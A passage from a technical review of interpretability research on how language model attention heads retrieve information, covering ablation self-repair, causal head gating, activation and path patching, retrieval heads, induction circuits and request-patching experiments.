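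McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They first calculated each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output raised the score of the predicted token with everything else held fixed. They then replaced the output of the layer's attention heads with output from other prompts and let the change affect later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total loss in score was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input. In one example, removing attention in layer 18 caused attention in layer 20 to contribute much more than before. In the middle layers, the changes downstream restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

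Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. The size of this repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

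Some of this repair comes from backup heads, which do a job when the usual heads don't, and some comes from components that normally counteract the removed one. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such opposition already occurs in the intact model, which would mean that much apparent repair involves no new activity.

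The rest of the compensation comes from rescaling. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the scores get larger. Suppose a token's score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the divisor shrinks by a factor of 1.02. The new score is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They advise against replacing a head's output with zeros because this can change the vector's length especially strongly.

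Backups are the most serious problem in finding a component that controls retrieval. Suppose head A determines which passage the other heads read, and head B, in a later layer, does the same only when A hasn't. Removing either head alone changes nothing, because the other can select the passage. Testing one head at a time therefore makes both look unnecessary, even though the model fails when both are removed.

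*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how badly single ablations miss backup heads. It tested a circuit in the small model GPT-2 that copies a person's name to the end of a sentence and has eight known backup heads. Ablating one head at a time barely distinguished the backups from other heads, scoring 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring how much more each head mattered after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. To use this method, researchers must already know which heads to remove first.

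It is unclear how well a model would repair the loss of a controller. McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda both measured direct contributions to the next token, whereas a controller would act mainly by changing what other components read. Repair was incomplete on average in both studies, so ablation usually still has some effect.

A signal in the residual stream may control retrieval, with the attention heads only taking part in it. In one experiment, Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the residual stream that the main name-copying heads read, and the backups started copying names too. Both groups seem to respond to a shared signal that the main heads normally remove after copying the name, though Rushing and Nanda present this explanation as speculative.

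### Fitting a gate to every head

Nam and colleagues avoid the one-at-a-time problem by adjusting all of a model's heads together, a method they call causal head gating. They multiply each head's output by a gate g between 0 and 1, leave the model's weights unchanged and train the gates to make the correct text for a task as probable as possible. Heads that help end up with gates near 1, and heads that do harm end up near 0. If a head makes no difference, however, its gate could settle anywhere. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, with an extra term in the quantity they minimise:

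loss = −Σ log P(correct text) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(g)

The first sum runs over the examples and the second over the heads, and σ⁻¹ is a function that increases with g. A positive λ nudges every gate towards 1 and a negative λ nudges it towards 0. The nudge is too weak to move the gate of a head that matters much. Writing g⁺ and g⁻ for a head's gate in the two cases, Nam and colleagues sort the heads as follows:

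- Facilitating heads have high gates both times, and their score is g⁻.
- Interfering heads have low gates both times, and their score is 1 − g⁺.
- Irrelevant heads follow the nudge, and their score is g⁺ × (1 − g⁻).

They applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on three kinds of task, and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. The table gives the percentage of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5. Ranges cover the four models.

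| Task | Overall | In at least one of ten fits | In all ten fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6 | 68–73 | 0.7–1.5 |
| Common sense | 27.4 | 57–75 | 3.0–18.7 |
| Mathematics | 52.6 | 74–81 | 18.3–38.3 |

On syntax, about a quarter of the heads facilitated the task, but only 1.4 per cent did so in every fit. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains many sets of heads that can each do the task, and that what a head does depends on which others are active. Redundancy would produce this pattern. If either of two heads can do a job, the nudge towards 0 closes the gate on one of them, and chance may decide which. The results count against the idea that most heads have fixed roles. They are weaker evidence against the idea of a small controlling core, because 1.4 per cent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B is about 14 heads.

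The method identifies heads that matter but doesn't show what they compute, so a facilitating head may only take part in retrieval. A contrastive version tests control more directly. Nam and colleagues used six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, and presented each either through ten examples or mainly through an instruction. They trained gates on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to make the model fail with examples but still succeed with instructions, using five tasks at a time and testing on the sixth. Accuracy on the held-out task fell to zero with examples, but held up well with instructions for three of the six tasks. Gates trained for the opposite effect preserved performance with examples on four tasks. When the held-out task was turning singulars into plurals, these gates reduced accuracy from 98 per cent to zero with instructions, but only from 98 to 92 per cent with examples.

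This suggests that the model does not use the same set of heads to work out what the prompt asks for in every form of the request. The evidence is not conclusive, because gates trained to ruin performance may do so by disrupting something that both versions use in slightly different ways. The separation also failed on some tasks.

### Moving an activation into another prompt

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, tests whether a component is sufficient. It misleads when the activation contains information other than what the researcher means to test, because the model's answer may then change because of some other difference between the prompts.

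Quirke tested how often this matters for heads that already looked like good candidates, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Heads qualified if removing them hurt performance on one kind of problem more than on the others, a probe could read the kind of problem from them, and restoring their original activations repaired the damage. Researchers commonly accept this combination as evidence of a head's role. Quirke also moved the activation into a prompt that asked for a different computation and checked whether the model then performed the computation from the activation's source prompt.

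On clock-time problems, removing Qwen's five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, making it about 6.5 times less probable. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the ablation damage, whereas restoring it only where the model answers repaired 6 per cent. From these results, this head could well be the component that passes on the instruction to add. Quirke then moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.338, so the activation had evidently carried over something about the prompt in general.

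All eight heads and groups of heads that passed the earlier tests in this way failed the transfer test. Some had no effect, some moved the answer in the wrong direction and some did no better than the controls. The tests covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 problems of each type.

A transfer may fail because the head doesn't carry the instruction, or because it does but other components outweigh it by reading the new prompt's own instruction. In Quirke's checks, adding a function vector, an activation known to carry a task, raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 26.7 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open. The same vector did nothing when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke therefore doesn't rule out a transferable state, which might lie in the MLPs or in larger groups of heads. Whichever explanation is right,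 none of the tested heads was enough to determine the operation on its own. These experiments concern how a model chooses a computation, and choosing a passage to read could work differently.

### Ignored, relayed or recombined

Path patching restricts the intervention further by letting the changed activation reach only one later component, such as the query of a particular head, while keeping the other routes at their original values. This can show that one component acts by changing what another reads, as a controller of retrieval would have to. It can still mislead researchers about where the information came from, because several routes may lead to the same query.

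He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, devised an experiment that also shows what the receiving component does with the information. In one text, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second text, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. One module of the model knows who holds what, and another knows where everyone is. They run the model on the first text, ask "Where is the football?" and replace the message from the holder module with its message from the second text. There are three possible answers:

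- "Room" means that the location module ignored the new message.
- "Kitchen" means that it relayed an answer already worked out elsewhere.
- "Hospital" means that it recombined the message, which named Bill, with its own record of where Bill is.

An ordinary patching experiment usually can't distinguish relaying from recombining. If Bill were in the hospital in both texts, either one would give "hospital".

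He and Wu built a language model of 6.9 million parameters for this purpose, in which modules can exchange information only through a shared message called the workspace. They trained it only on the final answers, so the model had to learn what the messages should contain. Four such models correctly answered 98 per cent of new questions that needed both modules. Switching the workspace off lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that one module could answer alone. After the message transplant, the models gave the recombined ("hybrid") answer in 97 per cent of 2,048 cases, against 0.4 per cent without intervention.

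In a restoration test, He and Wu kept the transplanted message but gave the location module the queries from its undisturbed run. This restored the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. In an installation test, they kept the original message and inserted only the queries that the transplanted message had produced. This reproduced the transplant's output, again in 2,047 cases. Random changes of the same size to the queries left 93 to 97 per cent of the effect in place. In this task, the message therefore controls retrieval by changing whose record the location module reads, while the location module carries out the retrieval.

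The same architecture can also learn to relay. He and Wu trained two models in which the sending module could read both kinds of record. While training one of them, they scrambled the receiving module's records so that only the sender could work out the answer. Accuracy, ablation and ordinary patching did not distinguish the two models. Both answered nearly every question, both failed without the workspace, and an ordinary patch moved both to the second text's answer in all 512 cases. With three distinct answers, however, the model trained on scrambled records relayed in 511 of 512 cases, while the other recombined in all 512.

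In another design, one module could read every record and the output could draw on the workspace directly. These models answered every question correctly, but replacing the message that the modules received changed none of 2,048 outputs. A model can therefore perform perfectly while hardly using a channel built for sharing information.

### From a purpose-built model to ordinary ones

The 97 per cent figure does not indicate how often ordinary transformers recombine information, because He and Wu decided in advance which module could read which facts and which one would answer. An ordinary transformer has no such divisions, and information can reach a head by many routes. The purpose-built models do show that accuracy, ablation and an ordinary patch can all give the same result for opposite mechanisms, and using a larger model would not remove that ambiguity. They also show that the three-answer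 test works where the right answer is known, since it identified the mechanism correctly in all 4,096 cases on small networks built either to relay or to recombine.

He and Wu also made their model somewhat more like an ordinary one by adding a second route between the modules. They trained two such models with the workspace switched off half of the time, so that the second route could serve as a backup. When the workspace's messages were then replaced with zeros, the models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512, so an ablation study would have suggested that the workspace was nearly unnecessary. Yet the transplant turned 76 and 134 answers into hybrid ones, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. The path test showed where the information took effect but not which route it took, because restoring the location module's queries undid changes that arrived by either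 route.

Finally, He and Wu tried the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. They first asked the model who owned something, and it answered with a name. It then saw a table of names and locker codes and had to give the code for the person it had named. They replaced the activation at that name in its earlier answer with one from a conversation where the answer was a different person. Hybrid answers, here the new person's code in the original table, rose from 12 to 71 out of 128.

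The transplant changed 72 outputs. He and Wu applied the two path tests to the attention weights of the answer position in layers 20 to 27, and both tests succeeded in 70 of those 72 cases, compared with 2 for random changes of the same size. Restoring only the values that the answer position read brought back the original output in just 18 cases. The transplant thus acted mainly by changing where the model read. When He and Wu replaced the name's keys and values with averages, the model still answered 69 questions correctly, down from 100, so it could evidently get the name from elsewhere in the context. This may help explain why the other 56 outputs did not change.

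This is good evidence that a retrieved item can control a later retrieval in an ordinary transformer, at least in a small model doing a simple lookup. The case was also easy because He and Wu already knew which token carried the message and which table the model would use. They suggest next applying the test to the workspace-like representations that other researchers have found in large models with the Jacobian lens, a method for reading activations. That would first require identifying the components that read from those representations.

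## Which attention heads fetch information from the context?

Only attention heads carry information from earlier text to the current token. Researchers first explained this process in detail for induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before.

### Continuing a repeated sequence

Suppose a text contains the words "light cat table water" and, much later, "light cat" again. At the second "cat", an induction head attends to "table", the word that followed "cat" the first time, and makes it more probable as the next word. The word "cat" does not resemble "table", so a query for "cat" has nothing to match there unless the model has prepared the key in advance. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, describe how two heads in different layers manage this:

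1. In an earlier layer, a head attends from each position to the one just before it. When the model reads the first "table", this head adds to the residual stream there the information that the preceding word was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key for "table" from that enriched vector. At the second "cat", its query matches this key, and the head copies "table".

The first head helps store the information and the second retrieves it. In a variant of the circuit, one head instead works at the second "cat". It finds the first "cat" and copies its position, which the induction head then uses in its query to find the next word. Both versions come from two-layer models without MLPs, and Li and colleagues expect heads in large models to behave in more complicated ways.

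In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are important, and linked them to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from its prompt. A common test uses a random sequence of tokens that appears twice, so that nothing the model learned in training helps it predict the second half. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-2 small such a sequence, its clearest induction head attended mostly to the start of the text during the first half and to the token due next during the second. It also attended somewhat to that token's neighbours, much as people recalling a word list tend to move from one word to those they studied just after it.

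The query in this simple kind of induction head depends on the current word, so the head would read "table" whatever request the prompt contained. To answer a question about a long document, a model also needs heads whose attention depends on the question.

### Heads that copy from a long text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for such heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They count a head as copying a token if two conditions hold when the model writes that token: the token occurs in the needle, and the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. The head's retrieval score is

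score = (number of needle tokens the head copied) / (number of tokens in the needle)

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", with each word a single token, and the model reproduces it in full. When the model writes "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", a head's largest attention weight falls on the matching word in the needle. For the other three words, the largest weight falls on the start of the text. The head has copied three of the six tokens, so it scores 0.5. Only the position of the largest weight counts, so a head that gives "sandwich" 30 per cent of its attention scores the same as one that gives it 90 per cent, as long as every other word gets less.

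For each model, Wu and colleagues hid each of three needles at 10 depths in texts of 20 lengths, from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They checked that the model could not answer without the text, averaged each head's score over roughly 600 tests, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, between 45 and 73 per cent of heads scored exactly zero, and 3 to 6 per cent passed the threshold. Further training on longer texts or on conversations hardly changed which heads passed. Head scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and the models further trained from it, but below 0.1 between families.

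Then they masked heads, starting with the highest-scoring, on a new set of needle tests. With 50 heads masked, about 5 per cent of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did much less damage. The models failed gradually. With the strongest heads masked, a model might still mention the sandwich but leave out the park. As more heads were masked, it made up fluent answers that had nothing to do with the needle.

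These heads also matter outside needle-in-a-haystack tests. Masking them lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1 per cent, while masking random heads had no significant effect. Masking these heads also made the model much worse at step-by-step reasoning, which requires going back to the question and to its own earlier steps. It made little difference when the model answered exam-style questions directly, largely from parametric knowledge.

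By the tests for a controller, retrieval heads are therefore necessary for retrieval, and masking them does fairly specific damage. There is less reason to think that they also select what to retrieve. When an unmasked model copied an irrelevant passage, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place. The copying worked, and the error lay in whatever had directed the heads there. When the model made something up, the heads attended mostly to the first token.

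### Heads that read without copying

The retrieval score misses any head that finds the right passage without copying a word from it. In the NoLiMa question about who has been to Dresden, a head could attend to "Semper Opera House" and supply the information the model needs. But the answer is "Yuki", so the head never attends to the token the model writes and scores zero.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measure attention while the model reads the question. For each token of the question, they add up the attention that a head gives to all tokens in the relevant passages, and then they average over the question:

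score = (1 / number of question tokens) × (total attention from the question to the relevant passages)

If a question has four tokens, and a head directs 10, 20, 40 and 10 per cent of their attention to the relevant passage, its score is the average, 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also replaced Wu and colleagues' needle, which stands out from its surroundings, with realistic questions for which the other passages are plausible distractors. They found the heads with fewer than a hundred examples.

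In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads did much less damage. This is surprising because the copying heads were identified on the needle test. Perhaps the model needs the query-focused heads to locate the passage, whereas other heads can take over the copying. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require intervening on the path from one group of heads to the other.

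The attention of these heads is a good indicator of relevance. Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by the attention they received from 16 of the heads, minus the attention they received when the question was just "N/A". On long chat histories, the ten top-ranked passages included 91.8 per cent of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3 per cent using all of the model's heads and 79.2 per cent using the better of two dedicated search models.

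### Do the same heads do the work every time?

Both methods average over many tokens or texts, so they don't show whether the same heads fetch information every time. Two papers from 2026 appear to give opposite answers.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, apply Wu and colleagues' two conditions to each token separately, so a head is either active or inactive at each step. Their needle is a long random string, which the model can only produce by copying. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 were active at least once. They compared the active heads with the 20 that had the highest average scores, and the Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged 0.35. The sets active at consecutive tokens had a similarity of only 0.28. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model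 uses a changing set of heads that no fixed list captures.

In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, by contrast, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) call the retrieval behaviour of heads "highly stable and largely input-agnostic". They place the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measure how much attention each head sends from the second copy to the first. They report that one such document is enough to divide a model's heads permanently into retrieval heads, the top 15 per cent, and local heads. When they briefly retrained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and let only its retrieval heads read the distant text, it still scored 85.5 on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 before.

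The two findings are compatible because they describe different quantities. For example, a head might copy three of every ten tokens in any text, though not always the same three. Its average would be 0.3 on every document, so one document would be enough to measure that average, even though the head switches on and off from token to token. Wu and colleagues had already seen both patterns. In one version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads responded only to particular words or contexts.

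Lin and colleagues' own figures also suggest that the changing heads come from a fairly small pool. They repeated the comparison with longer fixed lists and found that the similarity fell, which they took to mean that even a longer list leaves most of the active heads out. But the similarity has to fall when the list gets much longer than 13, since every added head that is inactive counts against it. If all 13 active heads were on a list of 100, the similarity would be only 0.13. The figures do set a minimum for how many active heads are on the list. A list of k heads together with the active heads makes up at least k heads, so the number in both sets is at least k times the similarity. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives:

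| Length of fixed list | Average similarity | Active heads on the list, out of 13.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.351 | at least 7.0 |
| 50 | 0.211 | at least 10.5 |
| 100 | 0.124 | at least 12.4 |

On average, then, at least 95 per cent of the heads active at a given step are among the 100 with the best average scores, about a tenth of the model's heads. The same calculation gives at least 89 per cent for Qwen3-8B and about 99 per cent for the other three models. Most of the 238 heads that were ever active must have been active only rarely. The heads that copy a token vary from one token to the next, but mostly within a group that can be identified quite well from average scores.

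Lin and colleagues also claim that the heads active at a given step are irreplaceable. They let the model produce a token, noted which heads had just copied it, masked those heads and ran the step again. This almost destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the string, while masking the same number of heads from the fixed list did much less damage. However, the comparison is uneven, because they chose the first group for its success at that very step, after seeing the result, and the second for its average success. Some heads on the fixed list were probably inactive at that step, so masking them would remove little.

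The scoring also counted a string with one wrong character as a complete failure, so a small error rate on each token would be enough to make most answers wrong, as with Wang and Sun's long values. As Lin and colleagues masked more of the active heads, other heads started to copy, including between four and seven from the fixed list. This self-repair did not stop accuracy from falling to zero once they had masked 20 active heads. The experiment shows that the copying at each step depends on the heads doing it, but not that those heads have abilities the others lack.

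A more practical comparison gave mixed results. Lin and colleagues trained a probe to predict which heads were active on questions that required combining several passages, and used the attention of five heads to select which parts of the text the model could access. In Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the heads afresh at each step scored 55.9, compared with 51.0 for a fixed five. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better, 53.9 to 49.9. In three other models, the changing heads were ahead by less than two points.

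### Does the model plan which heads to use?

Lin and colleagues looked in the model's hidden state, here the vector that leaves the last layer, for what determines which heads are active at each token. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the state's entries and the weighted combination of head scores that correlate most strongly. The state's correlation with head scores was 0.966 for scores at the same step, 0.931 for those one step later and 0.915 for those two steps later. They take this as a sign of an "internal planning mechanism".

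The correlation at the same step is not evidence of planning, because the last layer's output includes what all of that step's heads wrote and would reflect their activity even without planning.

The later steps look more promising, but the vector that Lin and colleagues measured can hardly be the plan. It is the last layer's output, which the model uses only to compute the scores for the next token. Later positions read keys and values computed from the vectors that enter each layer, so the last layer's output can influence later heads only through the token the model writes. An earlier layer could hold a plan that also shows up in this output, but the correlation would be a by-product of that earlier plan.

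There may also be a simpler explanation. A model in the middle of copying a long string will probably still be copying two tokens later. A state that reflected only this could be used to predict that retrieval heads will be active soon, without containing any instruction about which ones. To test for planning, researchers would have to change the state in an earlier layer and check whether different heads became active at later steps. He and Wu made a similar kind of change when they altered a name and found that the model then read a different row of the table.

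### Every head of one model

The studies so far looked for heads that do one particular job. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, instead surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B as the model processed ordinary prose, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60 per cent of all attention went to attention sinks, which are tokens, such as the first one, that receive attention when a head has nothing useful to read. The table shows where the rest went.

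| What the heads attended to | Share of attention without sinks (%) |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5 |
| Content words further back | 18.4 |
| Function words and punctuation further back | 17.3 |
| Sentence starts, numbers, brackets and the like | 5.8 |
| The token after an earlier occurrence of the current one (induction) | 3.4 |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5 |

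Classic induction therefore accounts for little of what attention does on prose. Hardly any head specialises in a single operation. Oskin divided attention into twelve kinds, and the most common kind made up only 23 per cent of the median head's attention outside the sinks. A "retrieval head" is thus a head that retrieves unusually often, and it does other things at other tokens.

Oskin tested which heads' attention helps predict the model's next word, and a small group stood out. Oskin used a rule that finds the earlier occurrence of the current word that the heads attend to and predicts the word that followed it. The best 16 heads were chosen on half of the novels, and their effect was measured on the other half. Adding the rule with these heads to a predictor based on word counts raised its agreement with the model's first choice by about 1.6 percentage points. Thirteen heads were among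 the best 16 whichever half Oskin used to choose them, all in layers 15 to 22 of 32.

These heads go beyond simple induction. They favour longer repeats, giving far more attention to a token that follows a two-word match with the recent text than to one that follows a single matching word. But they often read from the right place even when there is no such repeat. In one of Oskin's examples, the model completes "said the" from "said my convict to the sergeant", a phrase hundreds of tokens earlier. A rule that picked the occurrence with the longest matching run of words added just under one point, so the heads evidently respond to something about the scene or the people in it.

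Oskin identifies these heads with Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads. The evidence is incomplete, because Oskin ablated no heads in the census and did not check whether the same individual heads read from much further back. The layers do match, however. When the model successfully read a planted code at long range, its attention to the distant text peaked in layer 15.

A related experiment shows a limit on what these heads can find by meaning alone. Oskin planted an item among three similar decoys and asked about it either by name or by a description that shared no content word with it. When the item was a thousand tokens back, the models answered correctly from the description at least nine times in ten. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, all of them, including a 70-billion-parameter model, succeeded at most 16 per cent of the time. When asked by name, Mistral-7B still succeeded about nine times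 in ten at 32,000 tokens, as did the largest model at 128,000. So these models can retrieve by meaning, as Zhang and colleagues maintain, but this ability declines at much shorter distances than retrieval by exact word. The questions Zhang and colleagues asked about very long texts may well have shared some words with the relevant passages.

### Strengthening the heads

Masking retrieval heads shows what a model loses without them. Two studies strengthened them instead, which also shows how much the heads limit the model's use of long texts.

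Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, had a model answer ordinary user requests both intact and with its retrieval heads masked, then trained it to prefer the intact model's answers. The intact model's answer is always the preferred one, so nobody has to judge the answers. On HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. It improved most at ranking passages by relevance, from 13.7 to 18.2, and at citing its sources, from 3.1 to 5.3, though it remained poor at both. The training requests averaged only 64 tokens, so the gains did not come from practising on long documents.

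Some of the improvement doesn't depend on retrieval heads. When Ma and Okazaki masked the same number of other heads to produce the worse answers, Llama's score still rose to 47.2, which was about a third of the full gain. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 44.7 to 45.6 with retrieval heads masked and to 45.9 with random ones, although random masking made that model worse at shorter lengths. Ma and Okazaki suggest that the method works best where a few heads do most of the retrieving, as in Llama, because the other heads can't compensate for the masked ones. Training raised the scores of Llama's masked heads by 0.051 on average and those of its other heads by 0.001. This fits the idea that better retrieval heads caused the gain but doesn't prove it, because training can also change other parts of the model.

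In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intervened while the model was writing, without changing its weights. They first tested a puzzle in which the model must follow a path through a long list of connections, looking up one at each step. With 32,000 tokens of connections, Qwen3-8B chose the right next step only about 20 per cent of the time. Yet at most steps, its query-focused retrieval heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5 per cent by attention. The amount of attention that connection received had fallen sharply because so many others took a share, as outdated values did in Guo and colleagues' tests.

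Ye and colleagues' remedy makes every head give more weight to the text that the retrieval heads attend to most. Before each new token, they run part of the model, average the attention of 16 query-focused heads and select the tokens that receive most of it. They then add log β, with β greater than 1, to the scores of those tokens in all of the model's heads and run the full step. Attention weights come from exponentials of the scores, so this multiplies the selected tokens' share by β before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If the selected tokens had 10 per cent of a head's attention and β were 3, their share would rise to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 per cent.

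The table compares this method with two variants on Qwen3-8B. One uses random heads to choose which tokens to boost, and the other chooses the tokens once at the start and keeps boosting them.

| Task | Unchanged model | Retrieval heads | Random heads | Selected once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path puzzle, 16,000 tokens | 19 | 33 | 20 | 23 |
| LongBench v2 (reasoning over long documents), 64,000 tokens | 43.4 | 51.2 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
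| Multiple-choice questions on long texts, 128,000 tokens | 61 | 66 | 63 | 64 |

On the puzzle, nearly all of the gain depended on using retrieval heads and updating the selection at every step. On the other two tasks, random heads produced a little under half of the gain. At 32,000 tokens, the method raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on complete paths only from 1 to 2, though it raised a 32-billion-parameter version's score from 21 to 33.

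Ye and colleagues used the same 16 heads for every task, chosen on an unrelated set of questions. A fixed set of heads can therefore follow the relevant passage as it changes from one step to the next, because their queries change. Zhou and colleagues found that how widely retrieval heads spread their attention also varies. In a needle test, two tokens received 96.6 per cent of the attention, but for the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, it took about 8,000 tokens to account for 90 per cent.

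The gains are also evidence against the idea that retrieval heads control the rest of the model. If other heads already attended to the same places as the retrieval heads, forcing them to would add little. But the boost also applied to the retrieval heads, so the improvement may have come from their own stronger copying. Boosting the two groups separately would help distinguish these explanations. Even then, the intervention only amplifies a ranking that the retrieval heads' queries have already produced, so it doesn't show how the model computes those queries.

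## How does a model decide what to look for?

To explain why an attention head attends to one passage rather than another, researchers have to find out what shaped its query. Heads in earlier layers are the obvious candidates, since only they can bring in information from the rest of the prompt.

### Heads that redirect other heads

The clearest early case comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, but its average probability for the right name was only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy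 of 79.7 per cent for the same model and task, presumably on a stricter measure.

The model finds "Mary" by ruling out "John":

1. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two induction heads supply the same information by attending to "went", the word after the first "John".
2. At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy this information to the end of the sentence.
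3. In later layers, three name-mover heads compute their queries from the vector at "to". The copied information weakens the match with "John", so these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the link between the second and third steps with path patching. They replaced the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries with the one those heads make on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply. So in this task, the S-inhibition heads control where the name movers attend.

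The S-inhibition heads could pass on either the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues found that both matter but that position matters more. Altering the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by at least 88 per cent as much as altering the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The name movers therefore receive mainly a pointer, which gives the location of a piece of information instead of its content.

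If the model chooses a name by ruling out the repeated one, it should fail when both names are repeated. To test this, Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of passages, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, it did so in 0.4 per cent. This fits the explanation, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the explanation, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in these examples.

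The explanation is also incomplete. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the 26-head circuit with averages, the model kept 87 per cent of its preference for the right name. But removing all three name movers from the intact model reduced that preference by only 5 per cent, because backup heads compensated. Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. The difference was as large as 87 per cent of the original preference, so other parts of the model must be able to produce much of that preference. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers, attend to the second "John", and the reason remains unknown.

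The experiments cover only one task, so they don't show whether the S-inhibition heads direct retrieval in other kinds of prompt. The test sentences also contain no explicit request that could be varied. The circuit may not even carry over to GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. In a preliminary look at that model, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer did not attend to the two names.

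### Moving a request from one prompt to another

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, looked for something more general. They built 15 tasks in which each prompt contains a context, such as a story, and a request, such as a question about it. Within a task, any request makes sense for any context. Take two prompts of this kind:

- The first tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city. The answer is "London".
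- The second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The answer is "Bob".

Variengien and Winsor run the model on the second prompt but, at one layer, replace the last token's residual stream vector with the one from the first prompt. The earlier positions still hold Bob's story and the question about his name. If the model answers "Bob", the replacement came too early to matter, because later layers could still read the second prompt's question. If it answers "London", the vector already contained the first prompt's answer. If it answers "Paris", the vector contained the first prompt's request but not yet its answer, and the later layers applied that request to Bob's story. This work is one of those that He and Wu say they modeled their own three-answer test on.

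In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, the outcome on question-answering prompts depended on the layer at which the vector was replaced. Replacing it before layer 13 changed nothing, and replacing it after layer 27 made the model give the first prompt's answer. At layers 15 and 16, the model gave the combined answer, the equivalent of "Paris", as reliably as it normally answers questions. Variengien and Winsor call this effect request-patching. They conclude that the middle layers at the last token represent the request and that later layers carry it out. They suspect that the model computes much of the request earlier, at the question's tokens, and that attention then moves the result to the last token.

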